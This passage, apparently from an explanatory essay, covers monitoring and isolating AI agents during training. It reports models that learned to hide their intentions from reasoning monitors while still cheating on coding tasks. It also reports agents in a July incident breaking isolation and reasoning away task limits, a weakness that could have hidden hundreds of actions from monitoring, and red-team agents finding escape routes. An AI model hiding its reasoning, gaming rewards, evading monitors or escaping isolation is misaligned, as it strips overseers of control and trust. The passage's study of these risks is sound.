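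It is less certain how much the monitors catch. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor that could read a model's reasoning caught 95% of systematic cheating in coding tasks, compared with 60% for one that saw only its actions. When they also penalised the model for suspicious reasoning, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating, which is another example of the absent-supervisor problem. OpenAI's newer guidelines therefore keep automated graders from seeing the reasoning, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

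OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the July break-in. The monitor wasn't running on those evaluations, and the company had since improved it using the kinds of behaviour found in the investigation. A test on an incident that was not used to improve the monitor would be more convincing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the evaluators had not verified this.

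Monitoring language models will probably get harder. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has found monitoring more difficult as capabilities increase, so it wants shared safety standards to first address whether developers can still monitor their models.

### Objects, undo and lists of disasters

Sophie had five objects to choose from, and when a person clicked on one, she usually had only one possible action. A computer agent can write any command, so marking a file as important would still leave it free to read the file, delete it or send it to a stranger. The closest equivalent to Sophie's guidance is a short list of permitted tools and destinations. This limits the agent much better than a mark would, although a permitted tool may itself let the agent get around the limits.

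The ability to undo actions carries over better, as long as the agent works on an isolated machine. People can delete the machine after each attempt and start from a saved copy, so they can discard the effects of a harmful command as easily as a bad answer. Deleting the machine doesn't undo a message to an outside company. In Anthropic's study of agents in ordinary use, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but at the assumed pace of 3,000 actions a second, that would be 24 a second. The share in training could be quite different.

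OpenAI's offline training can be seen as a way to make more actions reversible, but it works only if the isolation holds. Before training resumed, the company tested the isolation by having teams of agents try to break out. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection for purposes such as logging. The company says it has fixed these flaws. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that training relies more on isolation and monitoring than later stages do because the model's behaviour is less certain during training.

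A list of disasters is the hardest part to apply to language models. In the kitchen, a designer could list every object that must not go into the oven. OpenAI could forbid internet access in general, but its agents used weaknesses that nobody had known about. A rule like "stay within the task" covers these cases in principle, but some program or person has to recognise a violation, and several agents in the July incident reasoned away the question of whether they were violating the rule.

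An offline environment also leaves out some hazards the agent will face later. Websites in a stored copy don't change when the agent submits a form, and no one loses data. Like a robot whose guide always kept it away from the stove, a model may therefore not face the consequences of a careless action until after release, when it works with live accounts.
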